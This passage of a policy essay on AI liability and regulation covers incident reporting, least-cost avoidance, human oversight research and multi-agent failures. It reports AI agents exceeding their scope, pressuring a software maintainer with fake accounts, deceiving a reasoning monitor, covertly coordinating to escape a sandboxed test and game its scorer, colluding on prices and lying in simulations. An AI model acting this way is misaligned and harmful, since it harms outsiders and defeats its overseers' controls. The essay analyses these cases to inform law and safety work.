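The American state laws have a similar problem, because their shared definition of a "critical safety incident" mostly requires actual harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that this counts only if the model's behaviour also shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer may not know this until it has investigated, and by then it may already have decided that it had nothing to report.

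California's law also covers only incidents that involve a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's internal model exceeded that threshold. LawAI recommends requiring frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training. Compute would still determine which developers the law covers, but they would have to report incidents even when a smaller model caused them.

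LawAI would also replace the harder judgements with observable events, such as the theft of an unreleased model's parameters or a cyberattack by a model acting on its own. These would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. The list would still miss unexpected kinds of incident, so LawAI wants a state agency to be able to add to it without waiting for legislators.

The EU's draft guidance on its separate incident-reporting duty for high-risk systems has a different gap. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the draft for focusing on one agent failing once. In the lending case, both agents worked as their owners intended and the harm built up over many loans, so both companies might fail to recognise it as an incident.

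### When a definition decides who can legislate

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the original sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, also released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of frontier models for three years. States could still have regulated how people deploy AI and enforced general laws, such as those on consumer protection and product liability. The meaning of "development" would therefore have determined which problems a state could address.

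American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* finds it sensible in principle for the federal government to regulate development and states to regulate deployment, because national security concerns affect the whole country and states have traditionally protected consumers. But it notes that frontier systems keep changing after release, as companies fine-tune them, update them and build them into other products, so it is unclear where development ends and deployment begins.

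Under the three-year ban, a state could probably have responded to the unequal loan terms by requiring lenders to compare their loans by district, because that rule concerns the use of AI. But it probably couldn't have required the developer of the lender's model to test for bias before release, because the draft would have blocked state standards for evaluating frontier models.

The state might instead forbid lenders from using any model that hadn't passed a bias test. This rule would apply only to lenders, but every developer that wanted to sell to them would need a model that passed. A lender could argue that the state was in effect regulating model development, and a court would have to decide whether the state had the power to protect borrowers in this way.

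## Who is able to prevent the harm?

A state that wanted to end the unequal loan terms could make lenders compare their loans by district, or make developers test their models for bias. Even if the courts allowed both, legislators would still have to decide which company should do the work. One answer from the law of accidents is to choose the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, which Curl and Rozenshtein call the "least-cost avoider". The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

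Whether someone was negligent is a separate question, because a court can find that a lender should have paid for an audit without asking whether another company could have prevented the same loss for less.

### When one fix serves everyone

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model, and each has a 1 percent chance every year of losing $500,000 because of a fault in the model. Each company's expected loss is $5,000 a year. The developer can halve the risk for all of them by spending $1 million a year, or each company can halve its own risk with checks that cost $1,500 a year.

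| | 1,000 deployers at risk | 20 deployers at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss that either remedy prevents | $2.5 million | $50,000 |
| Cost of the developer's fix | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cost of the deployers' own fixes | $1.5 million | $30,000 |
| Who should act | The developer | The 20 deployers |

With 1,000 deployers at risk, both fixes are worth their cost, but the developer's is $500,000 cheaper. With only 20, the developer would spend $1 million to prevent $50,000 in losses, which the deployers could prevent for $30,000. The developer's fix becomes cheaper at 667 deployers.

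Requiring both remedies would waste money. Once the developer acts, each deployer's expected loss falls to $2,500. Halving it again would save $1,250 but cost $1,500.

If the law makes the wrong party liable, it can leave no one with a reason to prevent the harm. If only 20 deployers were at risk and the developer had to pay for all losses, the developer would expect to pay $100,000 a year and wouldn't spend $1 million to halve that. The deployers would have no reason to spend $1,500 each to prevent losses that someone else covered, even though their combined $30,000 would prevent $50,000 in losses. The opposite mistake is milder. If all 1,000 deployers were at risk and had to bear their own losses, each would buy its own checks, and together they would spend $500,000 more than the developer's fix would cost. They could instead pay the developer $1,000 each to fix the model, but every deployer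 would prefer to let the others pay.

Who can prevent a harm depends largely on whether the risk is common to all uses of a model. A model that invents facts will cause trouble for lenders, hospitals and law firms alike, and its developer can work on the problem once for all of them. But if a lender gives the model outdated records, only that lender's customers suffer, and the developer can't fix the records.

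Real cases rarely come with reliable figures. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested that instead of working out the cheapest precaution itself, a court could ask who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result, and then make that party pay. If a fault began in training, a developer with thousands of test results is better placed to do this than a dentist who rents the model to answer emails.

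A fix can also make a system worse for people who were never at risk. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a system that produces plausible but false medical information. The developer could train the model to be more cautious about medicine, the deployer could add warnings, a platform could label the content, and the user could check it. A more cautious model might protect patients but be less useful to doctors, and that loss wouldn't appear in the developer's budget. Curl and Rozenshtein expect reasonable people to disagree about who should act in such a case. They cite two law professors, Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen, who concluded that neither the developer nor the hospital is exactly the cheapest avoider when medical AI injures someone.

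As a starting point, they suggest that developers and deployers should deal with unpredictable failures, such as invented facts, and that users should be responsible for deliberate misuse. This makes sense when a court can reach the user and the user can pay.

### What each party can see and change

The party with the cheapest remedy may not know that there is a problem. Each company in the chain sees a different part of it:

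| Party | Can usually see | Can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, test results, patterns across many customers | The parameters, and filters on models it hosts |
| Software firm | Its own instructions, tools and product tests | What the agent can reach and when it must ask a person |
| Deployer | Its own records, complaints and results | Whether to use the system, for what, and with which checks |
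| Employee overseeing the system | One case at a time | The decision in that case |
| Cloud provider | How much computing a customer uses | Whether the customer keeps its access |

A developer can know less about its model's uses than the table implies. Wang and Barocas point out that the builders of a base model may not know how or why someone will fine-tune it, and that a firm can fine-tune it without knowing how they built it. If the developer has published the parameters, it may not even know who is using them.

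Cloud providers can act fastest. They already measure customers' use to bill them, and Curl and Rozenshtein compare a provider's power to cut off a customer with a bank's power to freeze an account. But a provider that sees only how many chips a customer is using can't tell whether the customer's AI lending agent is fair.

In the lending case, the lender could find the gap between districts in its records, but only the broker can stop its agent from settling too quickly. The broker's own tests gave it no reason to look for a problem.

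A legislature could match the duties to these positions. The lender would have to compare its loans and tell the broker about any gap, and the broker would have to investigate once it knew. The law would still need to put some pressure on the lender, because the lender earns more when the broker's agent bargains badly.

### How well people catch the errors

A deployer's cheapest remedy is often to have an employee check what the system does. In the example above, $1,500 would pay for about 37 hours of checking at $40 an hour. Since each of the 20 deployers has an expected loss of $5,000, the checks are worth paying for only if they prevent more than 30 percent of that loss.

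*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), provides the broadest evidence on people and AI working together. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons between the combination and whichever of the two was better alone.

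On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent, so people overruled the AI too often when it was right. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent, so people seem to have known when to trust their own judgement.

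This weakens the case for the common plan of putting a person in charge of a program that is better at the job, but it doesn't show that human oversight is useless. Most of the experiments involved single decisions, and they measured average performance. A reviewer who wrongly overruled ten good loan decisions and stopped one disastrous one could lower the average and still do more good than harm. The AI systems were also much weaker than today's, and few of the tasks resembled supervising an agent for hours.

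Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that told people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded from earlier research that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies may then do harm, because an agency can justify using a faulty program by pointing to the person overseeing it. Green would make the agency show, before it adopts a program, that the proposed form of oversight works. In the lending case, the lender would test whether its employees can spot unfair terms before relying on them to do so.

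A newer study, *Plan-Then-Execute* (Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju, 2025), looked at people supervising AI agents. In it, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out, and people could step in at either stage. This worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary while the agent carried it out. But wrong plans that looked plausible easily misled people.

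Better displays may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. A new way of displaying the agent's steps helped people find errors faster, and they felt more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy did not improve meaningfully. An employer could therefore mistake a reviewer's speed and confidence for accuracy.

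People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied users of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have learned to watch the work as a whole and step in when something looks wrong, which could be better than approving each action. The figures don't measure how many errors they missed.

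Together, the studies give legislators good reason not to treat human review as equivalent to fixing the model. Reviewers are most useful when they have knowledge the system lacks, for example that an applicant's income figure is obviously a typing error, and least useful when a fault produces fluent, sensible answers.

### The moral crumple zone

People may blame someone for failing to prevent harm even if that person had no real chance to prevent it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

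One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on them. Elish draws attention to the automation, which had left the pilots out of practice and then required them to take over in an emergency.

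The same problem arises with AI. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving tests and had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The operator was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator was later charged, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

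The operator could have braked, so the blame didn't fall on someone powerless. But Uber knew that people lose concentration when a machine does nearly all the work, and it could have monitored operators for this in every car. Because the danger was common to the whole fleet, Uber could have prevented it more easily than an individual operator could.

A court or an employer can guard against misplaced blame by imagining a different employee with the same training, information and time to decide. If that person would probably have made the same mistake, punishing the first employee won't prevent the next accident. The EU's oversight rules for high-risk systems are broadly consistent with this reasoning.

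### A test with two organisations in control

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

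Anthropic had trained the model, and AISI had set up the test. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, explains that it had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the developer's filters against hacking, to find out what the model could do at its most capable. Nobody had told the model not to use the internet against real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to conclude that the exercise had no solution within the rules. AISI also had no dedicated live monitoring of the test, so its security team noticed only later, when general monitoring picked up unusual data transfers.

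AISI could have prevented this incident with the least effort. It already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, and the same controls here would probably have kept the model away from the software project. AISI (2026) drew a similar lesson in October, writing that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

An even easier remedy would have been to tell the model clearly whom it must not attack. To test whether better information would have helped, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the task in a simulation from just before the model submitted the code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly,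 that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction in the summary is weaker than one from the user, but a deployer still shouldn't rely on a written rule to stop a model like this one. The deployer can block the model's access to things it might damage, but only someone who can retrain the model can remove the tendency.

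Whether the developer should have acted first depends on how many users share the risk, as in the example with 1,000 companies. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 other simulated cybersecurity exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, and six of the eight models did so at least occasionally, so the problem wasn't limited to AISI's test. Anthropic's later models did so in at most 1 percent of runs. But they were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

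In all of these exercises the model was told to hack something, so they don't show what it would do while processing loans. Anthropic took a similar view of four separate incidents in which an outside evaluation company had mistakenly connected Claude models to the internet. It considered the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. On this evidence, the fault occurs across cybersecurity work, but it is not yet known whether it extends to all uses.

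Neither organisation could explain the behaviour alone. AISI lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic had that information but found no single cause when it looked for the origin of similar reasoning in the four separate incidents. Its testing before release hadn't revealed how serious the problem was either. Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught those incidents. Monitors that can block actions as they happen caught them reliably. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's argument that its targets were simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

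A law that made only the tester responsible would have given AISI a strong reason to control internet access, but the next customer would still have received a faulty model. Making only the developer responsible would have given the tester less reason to fix its own network. Fixing the model and fixing the network prevent different accidents here, so the earlier warning about paying twice doesn't apply.

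The maintainer, who had no role in the test, was the last safeguard against the malicious code. Human oversight worked well here, with a reviewer who had the expertise and time to read the code and the power to reject it. But AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. It would be unreasonable to hold unpaid or unsuspecting outsiders responsible for catching the mistakes of other people's agents, even if they can sometimes do it with little effort.

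### Data that could settle the question

People argue about who can prevent AI harms partly because few records show who could have prevented past ones. California's SB 53, for instance, requires a developer's incident report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It doesn't require the developer to list who could have intervened.

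A more useful report would name everyone who had some control over the system and record what each of them knew at the time, what they could have changed, and roughly what that would have cost and how long it would have taken. If an employee was overseeing the system, the report would include how many cases they had to check that day and whether they could stop the system without a manager's permission.

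With enough of these reports, a regulator could find out which risks are common to all uses. Suppose it receives 300 reports that a model has given borrowers false information about their rights. If they come from 80 unrelated lenders using different software, the developer should probably fix the model. If 290 come from customers of one software firm, that firm should first check its instructions to the model. The regulator would also need to know how often each system ran without trouble. AISI's figures are useful because they include all 122 runs of the exercise, across seven models, not only the ten in which something went wrong.

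Companies that fear lawsuits will tend to report that someone else was in control. American aviation has a partial remedy. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently and can name several contributing causes, and the law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Something similar is starting in AI. AISI and Anthropic are giving METR, an independent evaluator, access to their records of the 2026 incidents.

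Incident reports don't show what share of errors a human reviewer normally catches, because nobody reports the ones that go unnoticed. Airports measure this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. A lender could do the same by adding 50 unfair loans to the thousands its employees review each year, and removing them before any reached a customer. If the employees caught 10, the lender would know that their review stops about 20 percent of such errors, too few to justify the $1,500 in the example.

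## Does making each part safe make the whole safe?

A lender can test how well its employees catch mistakes by slipping 50 unfair loans into their work, but this won't show what the lender's AI agent will do when it deals with a broker's agent. Laws that regulate one model, one use or one company at a time are mostly based on the assumption that if every part is acceptable, the combination should be too.

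For some harms, making each part safe does make the whole safe. If every lender in a town keeps its loan files secure, the town's loan files are secure. But this reasoning can fail when the result depends on how one part responds to another. Prices are the simplest example, because a little arithmetic shows what goes wrong.

### Two sellers that never exchange a message

Suppose two shops sell the same product, and each lets an agent set its price once a day. If both agents charge a high price, each shop earns 10 a day. If both charge a low price, each earns 5. If one agent undercuts the other's high price, its shop earns 18 that day, but the other agent charges the low price from then on, and both shops earn 5 a day.

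Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the agent cares about later profits. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on the next day's profit. At δ = 0.9, a profit of 10 counts as 9 if it comes tomorrow and 8.1 if it comes the day after. Keeping the price high is worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 ÷ (1 − δ)

and undercutting is worth

18 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 18 + 5δ ÷ (1 − δ).

Keeping the price high is at least as good when

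δ ≥ (18 − 10) ÷ (18 − 5) ≈ 0.62.

At δ = 0.5, an agent gets 20 from the high price and 23 from undercutting, so it undercuts. At δ = 0.9, it gets 100 from the high price and 63 from undercutting. Two agents this patient can keep the price high indefinitely without communicating. This is tacit collusion, which competition law generally allows.

If a regulator tests one of these agents alone against a simulated rival that always charges the low price, the agent charges the low price too. If the rival always charges the high price, the agent undercuts it every day and looks competitive. The high price lasts only if the rival would punish a cut, which depends on another company's agent. The owner's instruction to earn as much as possible over time wouldn't look suspicious either, since most businesses want that.

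Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, came close to running this test. They first gave a small open-source language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, single-round pricing problems. Its answers were within 5 percent of the correct ones, both for a monopolist and for a seller with a competitor. They then had two copies compete over many rounds, each told to value the next round's profit at 95 percent of the current one's. Prices settled in all ten runs, at an average of $1.80, between the competitive price of $1.47 and the monopoly price of $1.92. Two copies told to consider only the current round's profit settled at $1.47.

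### From petrol stations to language models

Economists found this behaviour in simpler software first. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different prices and keeps track of how profitable each one is. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of simulated rounds to learn this, so it was unclear whether it would ever happen in real businesses.

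Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied pricing software at German petrol stations, where it became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. In places with a few competing stations, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. We would expect this if the programs were responding to each other, but the adoption dates are estimates, and the study can't show what the programs were doing.

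Language models need far less practice. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2025) had copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other, and prices rose above the competitive level although nobody had told the models to collude. Small changes in the instructions affected how high prices rose. Garra repeated the test with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). The wording of the instructions affected prices in the same way, but prices weren't as close to what a monopolist would charge.

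Anthropic has since tested its own recent models in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), where three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but doesn't report how far the matched prices were above cost. Identical prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers in fierce competition also end up charging the same.

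All these experiments used similar agents, and real competitors may not. Keppo and colleagues therefore changed one thing at a time:

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that ignores the future | 10% |
| One agent that sees its rival's past prices and one that doesn't | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
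| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the same model, both patient | 21% |

The two-shop calculation explains some of this. If one shop notices a rival's price cut only with probability ρ, the weight the rival must place on the future to keep from cutting its price rises to 8 ÷ (8 + 5ρ). That is 0.76 with an even chance of noticing and 0.94 with a 10 percent chance, and few sellers are patient enough to meet the higher figure. In the last row, the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes that variety among models will solve the problem.

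Keppo and colleagues ran each version only ten times, in a market with one product and unchanging costs. A real petrol station has to deal with delivery prices, commuters and a nearby supermarket that sells fuel at a loss. The experiments are good evidence that agents can pass separate tests and still produce a bad price together, but they don't show how often that happens in shops.

Other simulated markets have failed in different ways. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), sellers run by language models undercut each other until they were selling below cost. This would benefit shoppers only until the sellers went bankrupt. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) put models in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both propose prices. The models did worse than human traders, who in such markets usually get close to the price at which supply equals demand. A law that targeted only high prices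 would miss both failures.

### When one company runs all the agents

A company that runs every agent in a team can test them together, but it may assume it doesn't need to if it has already tested the model they all use.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 12 tasks. Ten were consulting jobs based on real cases that American regulators had brought against companies. In one, a regional bank wanted to grow and raise its profits, which Countrywide Financial had allegedly done through discriminatory lending. The other two were software projects, such as a program for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis when the budget is tight. A single agent did each task, and then a team of agents running on the same model did it.

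With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' work was better for business than the single agents' work, but further from the standards of conduct Anthropic publishes for its models. Another AI system did most of the grading, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the consulting proposals without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 for ethics and the teams' 0.38. Single agents also refused more jobs, but that accounted for only about a fifth of the gap in the AI grader's scores.

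The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, a manager agent split each job into pieces, and an agent with a narrow piece, such as the financial projections, tended to ignore anything outside its instructions. Second, when an agent did raise an ethical concern, others sometimes stopped emailing it. Reviewers didn't help much. In one software project, an agent proposed recommending as much misinformation as possible because misinformation attracted more readers, and a second agent approved the plan even though its own design had been more balanced.

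Switching to a better model, Opus 4.5, shrank the ethics gap from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting jobs and almost eliminated it on the sepsis task, but left it unchanged on a news recommendation task. OpenAI's models showed a gap in only some of the scenarios. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which behaving badly was profitable, and every model they tested is now well behind the best, so their results are weak evidence about today's teams. But a company would have had to test the team to know which of its tasks the better model would fix.

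### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways groups of agents fail by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, the agents have compatible goals but get in each other's way. In conflict, their goals clash and they harm each other or bystanders. In collusion, they cooperate when people need them to compete or work independently, as the pricing agents do.

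In one of Anthropic's experiments, several agents failed to coordinate when they had to get jobs through a computer system with limited capacity. Each responded to delays by asking more often, up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Repeated requests do little harm when one agent makes them, so testing a single agent would probably have revealed no fault. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. When 30 agents started work on a computer game together, 18 gave their part of the project the same name.

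To study conflict, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about each other. The copies soon took each other for saboteurs. While trying to carry out this ordinary instruction, they locked each other's accounts and wrote programs that found and stopped each other's work.

Agents can also set off a chain reaction. The usual example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. A joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the trigger to an investment fund that wanted to sell $4.1 billion of contracts tied to the stock market. The fund used a program that sold an amount equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

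Tying the program's sales to trading volume didn't ensure that the market could absorb them, because volume can rise without new buyers. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which raised the volume. If they traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program would sell 900 in the next, and if passing them around doubled the volume to 20,000, it would sell 1,800. At one point these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. Prices began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds.

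People still argue about how much the fund's program mattered, and a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders that added to the pressure that day. Whatever each contributed, a check of the fund's program alone would have had to assume a trading volume, but the danger came from how that volume responded to the program. The five-second pause worked without anyone first deciding whose program was at fault.

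The lending case doesn't fit neatly under any of Hammond and colleagues' headings. The lender's and the broker's agents bargained as their owners intended, and borrowers lost even though neither agent was trying to harm them.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The largest known case of agents acting together against people's wishes is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way to leave each other messages on an internal system and later to reach the internet, and some searched other companies' computers for the test's answers.

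METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, examined about 1,300 transcripts. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the messages to help each other cheat between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The investigators didn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

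Some of the fault was in the individual agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the messages unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI also found that cheating had become more common during the training of the main model involved. A careful test of one agent could have revealed this tendency to cheat.

Working as a group made things worse in two ways. Agents shared what they discovered, so each could use methods it might never have found alone. They also treated each other's messages as permission. One agent had stopped because it thought running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's computers was outside its task. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on as if someone in charge had approved.

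The UK AI Security Institute's tests that month included a smaller example. Anderson notes that copies of Mythos 5 in separate runs coordinated through public code repositories, and that some used accounts other copies had created. In an earlier case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a group of human hackers split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to different copies of Claude, none of which had enough information to refuse.

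### Which laws would have reached them

A law on models would have had trouble with the attack on Hugging Face. The main model was internal, so a rule requiring approval before release would not have applied to it. According to METR (2026), the EU's safety duties cover a model above the compute threshold if it "is or will be deployed in the EU". Kwon and Casper (2026) find that some AI laws and bills also exempt research, without making clear where research ends and everyday internal use begins. The SAFE AI Act would at least require tests before internal use. But the agents broke out during a test of dangerous abilities, which laws on models require developers to run, so such a law would also need rules on how to test safely.

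A law on uses would have missed the attack entirely, because neither Annex III of the EU Act nor Colorado's law lists security research.

A law on companies fits this case best, since one company, OpenAI, trained the models, ran the agents and owned the computers they escaped from. OpenAI says the instructions and software it puts around its models for customers can cut the models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold, and that it hadn't used them in these tests. Its monitors, which would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, weren't running on the tests either. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages, but the people who dealt with the resulting problems in July didn't know what that meant. A law requiring OpenAI to monitor its internal tests and pass on warnings would have addressed all of this without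 mentioning groups of agents.

California's SB 53 is that kind of law, but its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight only if they could cause mass casualties or enormous damage, according to the California Assembly's analysis. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 and now want SB 53 strengthened.

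The two shops are different because a law on AI developers doesn't cover them. A law on uses might, if it listed pricing, but each shop would then test its own agent and find nothing wrong. The spying campaign falls in between, because one developer had all the tasks and could have seen the whole campaign by connecting them. If the hackers had spread the work over three developers' models, none of the three would have seen the whole.

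### Why rules on the parts may be enough

People who would keep the law on single models, uses or companies have good replies to all this.

Agents can correct each other. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1 percent. Even in the Hugging Face attack, some agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from copying private data. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), which compares the incidents with research on how crowds behave in emergencies, argues that a group's ability to correct its errors depends partly on whether its members can check each other's claims. That supports giving agents verifiable identities. But it also accepts that checking doesn't help when an agent knows the facts and breaks the rules anyway. Two copies of one model may well miss the same errors, too.

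Newer models also coordinate better with each other. When three copies of Mythos 5 each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, 98 percent of 120 runs ended in a truce, though some truces came only after one copy had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents each knew some of the facts about a decision and had to pool them to find the best option. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of the other models, but a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Anthropic concludes that more intelligent or better-behaved models don't automatically coordinate well.

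A developer can sometimes fix the bad behaviour of a group of models by changing one model. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending machine businesses, Claude models lied and formed price cartels. Anthropic blamed training meant to make them better at business and harder to exploit. It left that training out of Opus 4.8, and Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared. A law on models could require this kind of fix, but only after someone had put the models in a market together and seen the cartels.

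The strongest reply is that the law can change how a group behaves by placing duties on each owner. Garra tried three remedies for high prices. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. An active new competitor that priced at random had the largest effect. The third remedy, which draws on the economist Joseph Harrington's work, subtracted from each seller's profit the damages it could expect to pay for overcharging, and prices fell close to the competitive level.

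The two shops show how that works. Suppose a shop that takes part in the high price can expect to pay damages of 4.5 a day. The high price now brings in 5.5, and the weight on the future that sustains it rises from 0.62 to

(18 − 5.5) ÷ (18 − 5) ≈ 0.96.

Agents with a weight of 0.95, like the patient ones in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, would start to undercut. Each shop has its own reason to charge less, and the law never has to treat the pair as one entity. But a court could order those damages only if it knew the price was too high. Garra could calculate the competitive price because he had designed the market. A regulator would have to estimate it from the behaviour of all the sellers, so even if the law places the duty on each owner, the evidence has to come from the whole market.

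The same is true of the lending case. Requiring the lender to compare its loans by district is an ordinary duty on one company, but it works because the lender's records contain the results of the bargaining, which a test of the lender's agent alone would not show.

### Experiments that could decide

The disagreement is partly about how well tests of individual agents predict what the agents do together, which people could measure.

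Simulated marketplaces are an inexpensive way to start testing how AI agents interact. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found that some models were easier for other agents to manipulate than others, and that the gaps between models widened as the market became more complex. A simple test may therefore understate how badly the weaker models will do in a complex market.

*BazaarBench* (2026) has a better design for this question. A hundred agents running on the same model trade second-hand goods for 30 simulated days. The researchers then copy the market, give 20 of the agents a different model and let trading continue for another week, with every agent's history and stock unchanged. If testing the parts is a good guide to the safety of the whole, models that do well in separate tests should always reduce the number of failures when they join. A model with an excellent record that made the other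 80 agents behave worse would show that such tests are not a good guide.

OpenAI could run a similar test on its own incident by repeating the tasks in a properly sealed copy of its network, once with the agents unable to communicate and once with a message board. If 5 in 1,000 isolated agents attacked an outside company's simulated computers and 300 in 1,000 did so with the board, tests of single agents would have understated the danger 60-fold. If the two rates were about the same, the fault would be in the model, and a law on models or developers could deal with it.

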